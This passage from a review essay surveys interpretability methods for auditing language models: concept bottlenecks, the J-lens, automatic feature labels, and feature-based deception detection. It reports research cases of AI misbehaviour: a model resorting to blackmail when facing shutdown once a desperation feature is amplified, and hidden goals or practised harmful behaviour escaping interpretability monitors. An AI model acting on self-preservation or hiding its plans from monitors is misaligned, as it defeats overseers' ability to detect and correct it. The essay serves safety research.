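These unnamed channels are a larger version of the spare unit that Mahinpei and colleagues tried. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats any such bypass as a direct route for task information to reach the output, and notes that closing it can substantially reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a side channel makes it impossible to cleanly correct a single concept, because the channel may carry information about the same concept. Guide Labs tries to prevent this with a loss that separates the named concepts from the learned ones. That loss fell from 1.907 to 1.546 during the middle stage of training but rose to 2.863 after instruction training, so the two groups overlapped most in the version that people would talk to. Madsen and colleagues are unsure why, but one of their guesses is that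 an assistant's reply may involve quite different concepts from the user's message, which would make the concepts harder to predict.

The best evidence of how the concept module affects capability comes from Madsen and colleagues, who trained models with and without it while keeping the rest of the design the same. They found a small, fixed penalty across a thousandfold range of computing power. Comparisons with other companies' models also reflect differences in training. Before instruction training, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set, while five open models of similar size averaged between 27.9% and 55.4%. All of these competitors came out between 2023 and early 2025, and Guide Labs has not tried the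 method at the size of the leading models of 2026.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) shows how the company expects auditors to use the model. When a prompt leads the model to give instructions for making explosives, the auditor finds the concepts that contributed to the output, traces related training documents, and then suppresses those concepts while the model runs. But a concept can contribute to the output without being a good way to control it. Madsen and colleagues added short training phases that taught the model to respond when someone turned a concept up. In a test run, these phases raised the model's steering score from 1.088 to 1.189 and hardly changed its other abilities.

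An outside test gave much worse results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 descriptions of patients, 144 of whom needed urgent attention. They tried to correct its mistakes by changing the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of hazard. Suppressing those concepts worked best. In cases written by physicians, it corrected 17 of the 85 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 25 of the 47 it had caught. Suppressing random concepts corrected 26 and made it miss 29, which was not significantly different statistically from suppressing the chosen concepts.

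This counts against the claim that a named concept is a reliable control, but the test isn't very sensitive. Before any intervention, Steerling-8B flagged 35% of the hazards and about 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. Changing concepts can't bring out knowledge the model doesn't have. Basu and colleagues describe its concepts as medical, but Guide Labs drew them from general text, so few may suit triage. In a different model, Qwen 2.5 7B, a linear probe on the activations distinguished hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.98. Steering that model along a direction computed from its own hits and misses corrected 19 of 79 missed hazards and made 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. This was better than concept steering but left most of the errors in place.

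*Steerling-8B*, a forum post about the release of the same name, objects that training a model to produce readable concepts could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. This objection is too strong for the final step, where the concepts demonstrably contribute to each word's score, but it fits the earlier steps better. The concept module has only about 4% of the parameters and comes after all the transformer layers, so an auditor can see which concepts led to a word but not how the earlier layers arrived at those concepts. A model with a hidden goal could plan in those layers and pass on only the concepts needed to write a harmless sentence.

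The labels are similarly limited to what the text shows. Guide Labs' annotator tags passages by their content, which works for "explosives" or "legal advice". But the same sentence can be an honest mistake or a deliberate lie, and an annotator given only the text would tag both the same way. Developers who want a "the model is lying" concept would therefore face the same shortage of labelled lies as an auditor training a deception probe.

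### Dictionaries built from human concepts

Developers can build the dictionary that describes a model out of human concepts chosen in advance, without retraining the model to use those concepts throughout. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for one grammatical task in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers described each prompt by three attributes: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two appears first.

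They built a feature for each value of each attribute by simple averaging. The feature for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where that is true, minus the average over all prompts:

u(next = Mary) = E[a | next = Mary] − E[a]

The method reconstructs an activation by adding the overall average and the three features that apply to the prompt. It changes Mary to Mike by adding u(next = Mike) − u(next = Mary). If an attribute isn't linearly detectable in the activations, its features shrink to zero as the data grows, which helps guard against invented concepts.

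The researchers used these dictionaries as a standard for judging SAEs. To test approximation, they replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and checked whether the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstructions to see whether the preference disappeared. The human-chosen dictionary and basic SAEs trained on activations from this task did well on both tests, but SAEs trained on general web text, the kind an auditor would usually have, did not.

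To test control, the researchers edited one attribute and checked whether the model predicted the same next word as it did for a prompt in which that attribute really was different. They also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced, because an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could otherwise pass by swapping the whole activation, which would not be evidence of separate concepts. Basic SAEs did clearly worse than the human-chosen dictionary. Two newer types trained on the task, gated and TopK SAEs, came close to it, especially when the researchers could use whichever features brought the activation nearest to its target. These newer SAEs did less well when the researchers had to choose features by how closely their activity matched the attribute.

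The human-chosen features have an unfair advantage on interpretation because their meanings are set by definition. Makelov and colleagues therefore gave them a harder test and found that the model's attention scores broke down into a few interactions between features, mostly those expected from earlier work on this task. Many SAE features also matched an attribute, or a combination of attributes, with an F1 score above 0.8 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect).

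A dictionary of human concepts can therefore approximate a computation, control it and remain readable at the same time. But Makelov and colleagues took their three attributes from a 2022 study that had reverse-engineered how GPT-2 Small does this task, and they found that the choice of attributes mattered a great deal. Their prompts also followed fixed templates, and they accept that finding good attributes for a new task takes considerable work. Researchers choosing concepts for deception or a hidden goal have no comparable account of the computation to draw on.

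## Whether the units of a model's computation can be named

Makelov and colleagues could build a readable dictionary for GPT-2 Small because their task breaks up into things people have words for. Other computations break up into pieces that nobody would think to ask about, and one of the best understood examples comes from a network small enough for researchers to follow the whole calculation.

### Adding with waves

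In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, in this case one with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. The right answer to 100 + 20 is 7, because 120 is one full turn of 113 plus 7.

The network represents numbers as points on circles, in steps that *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out. For some whole number k, let

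ω = 2πk / 113

The network represents the first input, a, by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. As a goes from 0 to 113, each of these traces a wave that repeats k times. The network does the same for the second input, b. Its attention modules and blocks of neurons then combine the waves:

cos(ω(a + b)) = cos(ωa)cos(ωb) − sin(ωa)sin(ωb)

sin(ω(a + b)) = sin(ωa)cos(ωb) + cos(ωa)sin(ωb)

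This rotates the point for a by the angle for b. Because 113 steps make a whole number of turns, 120 lands on the same point as 7, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(ω(a + b − c)) = cos(ω(a + b))cos(ωc) + sin(ω(a + b))sin(ωc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other.

A single value of k doesn't separate the answers well. With k = 1, the right answer, 7, scores 1 and the wrong answer 8 scores 0.998. With k = 40, 8 scores −0.61, but 72 scores 0.998. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 7, 0.39 for 8 and 0.11 for 72. A few other wrong answers still score close to 2, and more frequencies (values of k) would separate those. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the networks that Nanda and colleagues studied used three to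 eight frequencies.

An auditor would describe this network as adding modulo 113. That description is correct and easy to check, since there are only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. Someone with only a list of the frequencies would know a lot about how the network works but might not notice that it adds. The trigonometric identities connect the two descriptions, but a person had to recognise them.

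Each description is also useful for something the other isn't. These networks memorise their training examples first and only much later start to get unseen examples right, a sudden change researchers call grokking. By tracking the waves, Nanda and colleagues found that the mechanism had been growing gradually in the weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) stresses that the mechanism's components appeared before the sudden improvement. An auditor who could only test whether the network adds would have seen no sign of this growth.

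On the other hand, "it adds" applies to every network that has learned the task, while the waves differ between networks. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* describes earlier work in which changing the training settings led to different circuits. Simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers on the clock, which would be 56 here, and transformers used far fewer. An auditor comparing several models would therefore want the human description, "it adds". Still, the waves appear in more than one design. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found that a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, used the same identities for modular addition with pictures.

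A mathematician could object that the waves do have names, such as "the cosine with frequency 40". Whether people can name a unit depends partly on what they have studied.

### Counting along a curve

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a computation of this kind in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In text with lines of fixed width, the model has to work out whether the next word will fit on the line. It receives tokens instead of letters, so it needs some way to count characters.

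The model represents the count as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of activation space. Sparse features divide the curve into sections, and each feature is active for a certain range of counts. The researchers compare these features to place cells, brain cells that are active when an animal is in a particular place. The model adds up the lengths of the tokens to find its position on the curve. Attention heads, the separate units within an attention module, then "twist" the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. The model arranges these estimates at right angles to one another, so that a flat boundary can separate cases where it should break the line from cases where it shouldn't. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model. They also found sequences of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions.

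Each of these features could have a good label, such as "about 40 characters into the line", but the separate labels leave out the shape of the curve, which the model's calculation depends on. An auditor would learn from the labels that the model tracks line length, but not how it computes when to break a line or why some sequences disrupt the count. Even if nearly every neuron has one main function that people can describe, as Cammarata argues, those descriptions might not explain the computation.

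### Splitting up the weights

Rotating a point and twisting a curve are operations, and a model's operations are in its weights. Some researchers therefore try to divide up the weights instead of the activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) treats all of a network's weights as one long vector θ and looks for smaller pieces, known as parameter components, that add up to it:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

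The network should need only a few of these components on any one input, and it should give the same output with just those few added together as it does with all its weights. Each component should also be as simple as possible.

Suppose a tiny network doubles its first input and triples its second. One component could hold the weight 2 and another the weight 3. If the two inputs are never nonzero together, the network needs only one component at a time, so splitting the weights makes sense. If both inputs are always nonzero, the network needs both weights every time, and the rule about using few components gives no reason to split them. The method therefore divides the weights according to which ones the network uses together, not according to people's concepts.

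This approach has two advantages over SAEs. The components have to add up to the original weights, so the method can't leave out part of the network the way an SAE's reconstruction leaves out part of an activation. A component can also include a mechanism that is spread over many neurons or works in several dimensions, like the curve for counting characters. But the pieces would add up to the original weights however they were split, so whether the components are real mechanisms depends on the method's other requirements.

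The main technical problem is deciding which components matter on a given input. The first version of the method estimated this from gradients, ran the network again using only the most important components, and trained them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sought components with the same properties in a different way. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced a newer version that uses ablation to look for components that are both necessary and sufficient for the output.

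If this work succeeds completely, researchers will have an excellent explanatory basis, and auditors may still have a long list of parts without names.

### Starting from the words a model could say

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They started with words the model could say, looked for the parts of an activation that correspond to those words, and measured how much of the activation was left over. They worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

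Their method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, starts with the activation h at one layer and one token. A small change to h will change the model's final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a table of these effects, showing how much each number in the final activation changes for a small change in each number in h. The researchers average this table over many pairs of tokens in a thousand ordinary texts:

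J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

The model normally turns a final activation into a score for each token in its vocabulary by rescaling the activation and multiplying it by a fixed matrix W. The lens applies the same steps to an earlier activation after J has carried it forward:

scores = W · norm(Jh)

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later. Each token also has a direction at each layer, called the J-lens vector, which researchers can use for steering or ablation.

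Averaging matters because one representation can have different effects in different contexts. Representing a spider might make the model more likely to say "eight" after a question about legs, or "silk" in a text about webs. Over many unrelated texts, these effects mostly average out, and the more consistent effect on the word "spider" remains.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the activation has numbers, so with enough J-lens vectors the researchers could reconstruct almost any activation. They therefore define the J-space as the set of activations they can build by adding positive multiples of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. In the layers where the lens gives readable words, about 25 vectors typically contributed more than random directions would. This isn't a count of separate ideas, because when the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in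 the J-space at any point, and only one or two at any single layer.

### How much is in the J-space

The J-space part of the activations never accounted for more than 10% of their variance beyond what random directions could explain. As the independent explainer *J-Space* (2026) points out, this doesn't mean the J-space takes up 10% of the dimensions or holds 10% of the information. A small part of an activation can have a large effect on behaviour, so the researchers also tested what the J-space does.

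In one test, researchers asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They calculated a concept vector for each possible answer by asking the model to "Tell me about" the concept, recording the activation just before its reply, and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a part inside the J-space, which typically had 6 to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. Then they swapped one concept for another, such as soccer for rugby, using only one part at a time, with both parts scaled to the same size. A swap succeeded if the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers.

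Another test used questions with an intermediate step that the model did not write out. To give the number of legs on "the animal that spins webs", the model first has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They then compared the parts inside and outside the J-space on 90 questions of this type, counting a swap as successful only if the new answer ranked first.

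| What the researchers swapped | Naming the chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Only the part inside the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| Only the part outside the J-space | 5% | 28% |
| Only the outside part, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows that most of the effect of the outside part came from later layers copying the concept back into the J-space.

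The naming result comes partly from the method, since the researchers chose J-lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. The result for two-step questions is better evidence that the model reasons with these representations, because the word "spider" is in neither the question nor the answer. A small part of the activation, with words attached, has this much influence on reasoning, which is good news for auditors.

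Swaps were less reliable in a broader test of whether different tasks use the same representation. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent. But across countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded at normal strength. Country swaps succeeded in 42 of 48 cases, and number swaps in none of 48. Either the model works with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representations of them don't align with the tokens for number words.

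### What the model can do without it

The researchers also suppressed the J-space as a whole. At each token, over a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors, except those for words the model was about to say. The model remained fluent and did about as well as before at answering multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammaticality, and finding answers in a passage. Under the strongest suppression, its accuracy on two-step questions fell nearly to zero. It did much worse than Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model with its J-space intact, at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding a simple cipher and writing sonnets.

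The results for factual recall are mixed. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. But performance on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge without answer choices, also fell below Haiku's level. Performance on mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate steps in its J-space.

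A model can also do a task that requires information in the J-space without getting that information from there. When the model read a Spanish passage, the word "Spanish" appeared in the J-space. After the researchers swapped it for "French", the model said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

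The character count is an even clearer example. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model passages with lines of fixed width. As the model continued a passage, it broke the lines in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. Replacing any counts in the forties with counts in the sixties didn't change where it broke the line. When they asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. So the model can put its count into words when asked, but it breaks lines without doing so. An auditor who read only the J-space during normal writing would see no sign that the model was counting.

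People can still name some features outside the J-space. After excluding features that just push the model to say a particular next word, the researchers found that at most about 15% of SAE features at any layer lined up with a few J-lens vectors. The features least aligned with J-lens vectors were mostly about syntax and bookkeeping, such as one for the first digit of a page range in a citation. People can describe that feature, even though no word in the lens's output for it does. The J-space measurements show how much of an activation the model is ready to put into words, which is less than people could describe by studying it from outside.

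### What the lens can miss

Since the lens has one direction per token, it can't directly show a concept whose name takes several tokens. For example, "blackmail" appeared only as "black", and "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, appeared as two separate words. The researchers tried to fix this by building a template lens for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote passages that the word would naturally continue. They averaged the model's activations just before the word and subtracted the average for other words, then corrected for directions that vary a lot anyway, as the ideal linear probe does. The new lens worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the original got much worse as the number of tokens increased. But someone has to choose the words in advance, and the template lens sometimes shows the final answer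 too early instead of the steps that lead to it.

Longer words still wouldn't show how concepts relate to each other. A list containing "user", "model" and "lying" is as ambiguous from the J-lens as it is from an SAE. The researchers also couldn't make sense of some lists, and the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the model's layers. They don't know whether the lens fails to read those layers or the layers contain nothing the model could put into words.

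The lens is also better at showing the results of a calculation than how the model reached them. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. An auditor could easily follow these steps, but they don't show how the model added 4 to 17. It might have used waves, or a method nobody has recognised yet.

For safety, the most serious limitation is that the model can do well-practised tasks without the J-space. In audits, the researchers used the lens to find signs of concealed motives, but they warn that a harmful behaviour could become automatic if training reinforced it enough. It might then leave as little trace in the J-space as breaking lines does. They can't yet predict which tasks will use the J-space, so finding no sign of a harmful plan there is only weak evidence that the model has none.

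Anthropic published outside comments with the results in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work. They point out that people often invent explanations of their own mental processes, and they recall earlier work at Anthropic in which a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually added them. Being able to report the contents of the J-space is therefore different from being able to explain the computation.

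In the same collection, Nanda accepts that models keep intermediate results in something like a working memory and that the lens gives useful access to it. He thinks the lens will help auditors form hypotheses, but expects it to miss things and produce many false positives. He also suggests that a concept might not use a shared direction if only one part of the model produces it and only one other part uses it. Such a concept could be important to a computation but hard to find with the lens.

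Nanda and two junior researchers repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They reproduced the core findings, though often with weaker effects. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks could be because the experiments contained mistakes or because the model is weaker. In two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so those tests didn't show that Qwen reasons through the intermediate concept. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy.

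Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including ones that mean "what does it mean" and "this sentence". The lens showed these tokens when Qwen read ambiguous text such as poetry and crossword clues. Steering against them made the model less likely to recognise a pun or continue a rhyme. The results are preliminary, and steering may have damaged the model in other ways. Nanda suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies have similar representations, which the lens can't show because there is no single token for them.

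### Do features become harder to name as models improve?

If newer models rely more on concepts that people don't have, naming their features will get harder. Some evidence on this comes from vision models. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) compared two supervised models, trained on images labelled by people, with four newer foundation models, trained on images alone or on images with text. The study used SAEs to extract features from all six models and analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

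Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where. Some then clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new image. The researchers scaled the scores so that 50 was chance and 100 was perfect. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers measured how well the descriptions fitted the images and how much participants agreed with one another.

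The larger supervised model scored 86 on the clicking task, while the four foundation models, which were about the same size, scored between 71 and 80. The supervised model also beat all four on both measures of description. Participants were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model that came last for both clicking and agreement. So a feature can seem easy to name even when people can't reliably say where it will be active or agree on what it represents.

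It isn't clear that greater capability caused the difference. The researchers found no significant correlation between interpretability and performance on three vision tasks, and concluded that the two are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to be very strong to be significant. In classification and segmentation (dividing an image into objects and regions), all the correlations were negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, so a moderate trade-off is still possible.

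Features were easier to interpret when they were active in a small part of the image, and in models that grouped things into broad categories as people do. This may partly explain why the supervised models, which learned from human labels, did well. DINOv3 is an exception among the foundation models. Its training encourages local features, and people could locate these about as well as the smaller supervised model's features, though they described them less accurately. Developers may therefore be able to make features easier to name without giving up capability.

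The study doesn't settle the question for language models, because its test relies on people clicking on a location in an image, and a feature for deception has no such location. The study also tested SAE features, so its results don't show which findings come from the models' own units and which come from the way an SAE divides up the models' computation.

### Teaching people new concepts

People can also learn concepts they don't yet have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned the game by playing itself, without human examples. They gave four top grandmasters positions that illustrated each concept, and the grandmasters got better at solving them. The researchers concluded that AlphaZero's knowledge may go further than people's and still be learnable.

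This is good evidence that people can learn to understand unfamiliar units. Nanda and colleagues had done something similar when they recognised the waves in modular addition. But four grandmasters are a very small and unusually skilled group. Chess also gives a fairly clear standard for whether someone has learned a concept, because some moves are better than others, and concepts involved in deception have no such standard. A grandmaster may also learn to use a concept without being able to explain it, while an auditor has to explain a finding to other people.

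*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) treats interpretability as a problem of communication between people and machines that have different concepts, and proposes inventing new words to address it. Some words would teach machines precise human concepts, and others would let people refer to machine concepts. A useful word should be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. As a demonstration, the researchers taught a language model one new word that controlled the length of its answers and another that made its answers more varied.

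Both words refer to things people already understood, so the demonstration is better evidence about controlling models than about learning their concepts. New words might still help with the J-lens. If a model learned to say a new single-token word, that word would have its own J-lens vector, and an auditor could look for it as they would for "fake" or "spider". But the auditor would have to learn the word's meaning from examples, and two people who studied the same examples could disagree about whether it applied to a new case.

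## Whether a label predicts what a feature does

Even when people agree on what a feature's label means, an auditor can rely on the label only if it correctly predicts when the feature is active and what the feature does. The usual way of producing labels checks a feature's activity only on samples of text and doesn't check its effects.

### How a feature gets its label

A dictionary can have millions of features, so researchers have language models label them. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe the standard procedure, which dates from 2023. Researchers run the model being studied on a large collection of text and pick out passages where a feature is active, usually those where it is most active. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description of what they have in common. A language model then uses the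 description to predict how active the feature will be on other passages, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

The first step shows the labelling model only the feature's strongest activations. Bricken and colleagues had already warned in 2023 that the weaker ones might have unrelated meanings. The scoring step may not reveal those meanings either. Suppose a feature has strength 10 on 10 passages about coffee, strength 1 on 100 passages about other things, and strength 0 on another 890. A labelling model given the top ten passages labels the feature "coffee". If the scoring model then predicts 10 for the coffee passages and 0 for the rest, the correlation between predicted and actual strengths is 0.96, which is excellent. But 100 of the 110 passages that activate the feature, or 91%, aren't about coffee, and they account for half of its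 total activity.

An auditor could ignore a deception feature's weak activations by raising an alarm only above some threshold. This works if the model's own deception activates the feature strongly, but it might activate it only weakly, for instance if the feature responds most strongly to novels about con artists.

The procedure also starts from passages that activate the feature, so the labelling model never receives passages that contain the concept but don't activate the feature. Absorption can cause such misses, and scoring on random text will seldom reveal them if the concept is rare.

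Finally, every step depends only on what activates the feature, so none measures its effect on the rest of the model. OpenAI's 2023 project to label neurons automatically had already shown that such labels can miss a neuron's downstream function and its behaviour on unusual text, as Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*. Researchers at Anthropic suggested in 2024 treating automatic labels only as hypotheses.

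### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results from *Scaling Monosemanticity* on Llama 3.1 8B, using public SAEs with about 32,000 features per layer and automatic labels. Some labels described their features well. A feature at layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model's stated favourite drink changed from a margarita to coffee.

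The label "references to coffee", given to a feature at layer 29, was less accurate. The feature was active on the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature behaved consistently, but its label was wrong. Similarly, a feature with a label about Morocco was active on "morsel" and "morals", and one with a label about exposure to hazards was active on a photographer's exposure settings.

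Another feature, labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee", was inactive on the word "coffee" alone. It was active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even in "cup of poison". A fifth, with a label about climate change, was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

The researchers also could not use labels to tell similar features apart. Three features in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but activated on different words and had different effects when steered. Layer 18 had five features about coffee or drinks that included coffee. For each one, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for the feature about café culture. Only two of the five were the most active feature on the terms chosen for them.

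These examples don't give an error rate, because Ronge and colleagues chose which features to examine and often tested them on only a handful of sentences. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern when the method is used where safety is critical. That seems right for an auditor who plans to rely on one particular feature, but such failures are less of a problem for a researcher who uses labels to decide where to look first and then checks them.

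Labels are also harder to check for the concepts auditors care about. It is easy to think of testing a coffee feature on the word "coffin". But a deception feature might also be active on sarcasm, negotiation, fiction or a discussion of AI safety, and the auditor has to think of these possibilities before testing them.

### From a concept to a feature and back

An auditor can start with a concept, such as deception, and look for the feature that fits it best, or start with a feature and look for the concept that fits it best. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two searches can produce different matches. The paper treats a concept as a set of examples and a feature as the set of inputs that activate it, so finding a match means comparing two sets.

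For example, suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts in which a model deceives someone and 400 stories about people who deceive one another. One feature is active on 90 of the transcripts and 300 of the stories. We can measure the match by F1, which is twice the overlap divided by the combined size of the two sets:

F1 with the transcripts = 2 × 90 / (390 + 100) = 0.37

F1 with the stories = 2 × 300 / (390 + 400) = 0.76

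If every other feature has an F1 below 0.37 with the transcripts, this feature is the best one for detecting deception by the model, even though its best label is "stories about deception". An auditor who searched the labels for deception by the model might therefore skip it. Starting from the transcripts would lead the auditor to the feature, but they might then give it a name that describes less than a quarter of its activity.

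Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They chose the best group of features for each concept, then labelled that group with the concept that fitted it best. The label differed from the original concept 80 to 83% of the time for broad concepts, whose features also covered the whole of another concept. It differed only 2.5 to 4.8% of the time for concepts that lay inside another concept's features and covered no other concept themselves.

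They also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, using nearly 169,000 tokens and concepts such as "begins with b". For each concept, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of the examples. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The one for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect something like a "b" near the start of the token. When the researchers went from each concept to a feature, then from that feature back to a concept, they returned to the original for only 0.3% of concepts.

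A label's score can depend on which tokens are in the test. In one case, a rule describing the "b" feature scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

First letters may be an unfavourable case, since a clean "begins with b" feature is of little use for writing ordinary text. The numbers also depend on the 70% cut-off.

### A million transcripts

A label can pass a reasonable test and still be of little use to an auditor if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are deceptive. A feature labelled "deception" is active on 80 of the deceptive ones and on 1% of the rest. The number of false alarms is

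0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

and the share of alarms that are right is

80 / (80 + 9,999) = 0.8%

If reading a transcript takes five minutes, checking all the alarms takes about 840 hours and finds 80 cases. The same feature would have looked excellent in a test with 100 deceptive and 100 honest transcripts, where it would have raised 81 alarms, 80 of them correct.

To make half of the alarms correct without losing any of the 80 cases, the auditor would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.008%. It is more practical to have a second detector read the flagged transcripts. If it also catches 80% of deceptive transcripts and flags 1% of honest ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 64 real cases and about 100 false alarms remain. That would make 39% of the alarms correct. The errors are probably not independent, though, because a novel about a con artist might well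 fool both detectors.

The 20 missed cases are harder to find. They are spread among the 989,921 transcripts on which the feature is inactive, so an auditor who read 1,000 of these at random would have only about a 2% chance of finding any of them. The auditor could therefore find nothing in a fairly thorough check and conclude that the feature catches every case. The misses may also have something in common, such as a kind of deception that the feature doesn't cover.

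A developer may still find such a feature useful. Reading 10,079 transcripts is much less work than reading a million, and the first few confirmed cases can help train a better detector. But the auditor can't treat an alarm as a finding, or the absence of one as evidence that a particular transcript is honest.

### Two features for green

A feature that is active in the right cases may still have no influence on what the model does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner ran into this problem at Anthropic and reported it informally in May 2026 in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*.

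Researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, in one word. Several transcoder features for green were active, and two of them, A and B, looked nearly the same. Both were active on the same token, in similar middle layers. Their top examples were mostly computer code that mentioned green, and the words whose scores they directly raised were all related to green. Suppressing feature B changed the model's answer to "Red", but suppressing feature A left it as "Green".

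To find out why, the researchers looked at the later features that A and B connect to. They took the connection strengths implied by the model's weights and adjusted them for how the features are active together on real text, so that connections the model seldom uses would rank lower. Feature A mainly led to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, such as "#6dbe5b". Feature B led to features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model more likely to output "green".

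If feature A is about green as a code, suppressing it should matter when someone asks for the code. The researchers tested this by asking for the hex value of green with feature A suppressed, and the answer changed from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So feature A did affect an answer, but to a different question. The label "green" was accurate for both features, but the researchers couldn't tell from it which one would affect the answer.

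The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. For example, three features looked as though they were about blue. One seemed to be about colours in general and another about red, green and blue as a set. The third was about naming the colour blue, and it was the only one that changed the model's answer to a question about the colour of a sapphire when suppressed.

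Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to be the causal one. The researchers repeated this with the features in different orders and converted the causal feature's rank into a score:

(rank − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that Opus always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| What Opus saw about each feature | Average score | Equivalent position in a group of five |
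|---|---|---|
| Top examples | 0.457 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 | 2.8 |
| Top examples and downstream features | 0.381 | 2.5 |
| All three | 0.355 | 2.4 |

Opus did only slightly better than guessing when it had only top examples, which is what a labelling model usually gets. Downstream connections helped, but the causal feature still ranked between second and third out of five on average. The size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only ten groups. The first row shows how little top examples help when an auditor has several plausible candidates. It doesn't show how well they work in general, because the researchers had chosen features that were hard to tell apart.

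Goel and colleagues also tried this on a question closer to an audit. Claude Haiku 4.5 played an assistant that learns it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. They had found several features related to desperation, with similar top examples and similar promoted words. Most were connected to features about discussing desperation, and only one to features that suggested experiencing and acting on it. They turned up each feature, and only that one made the model resort to blackmail.

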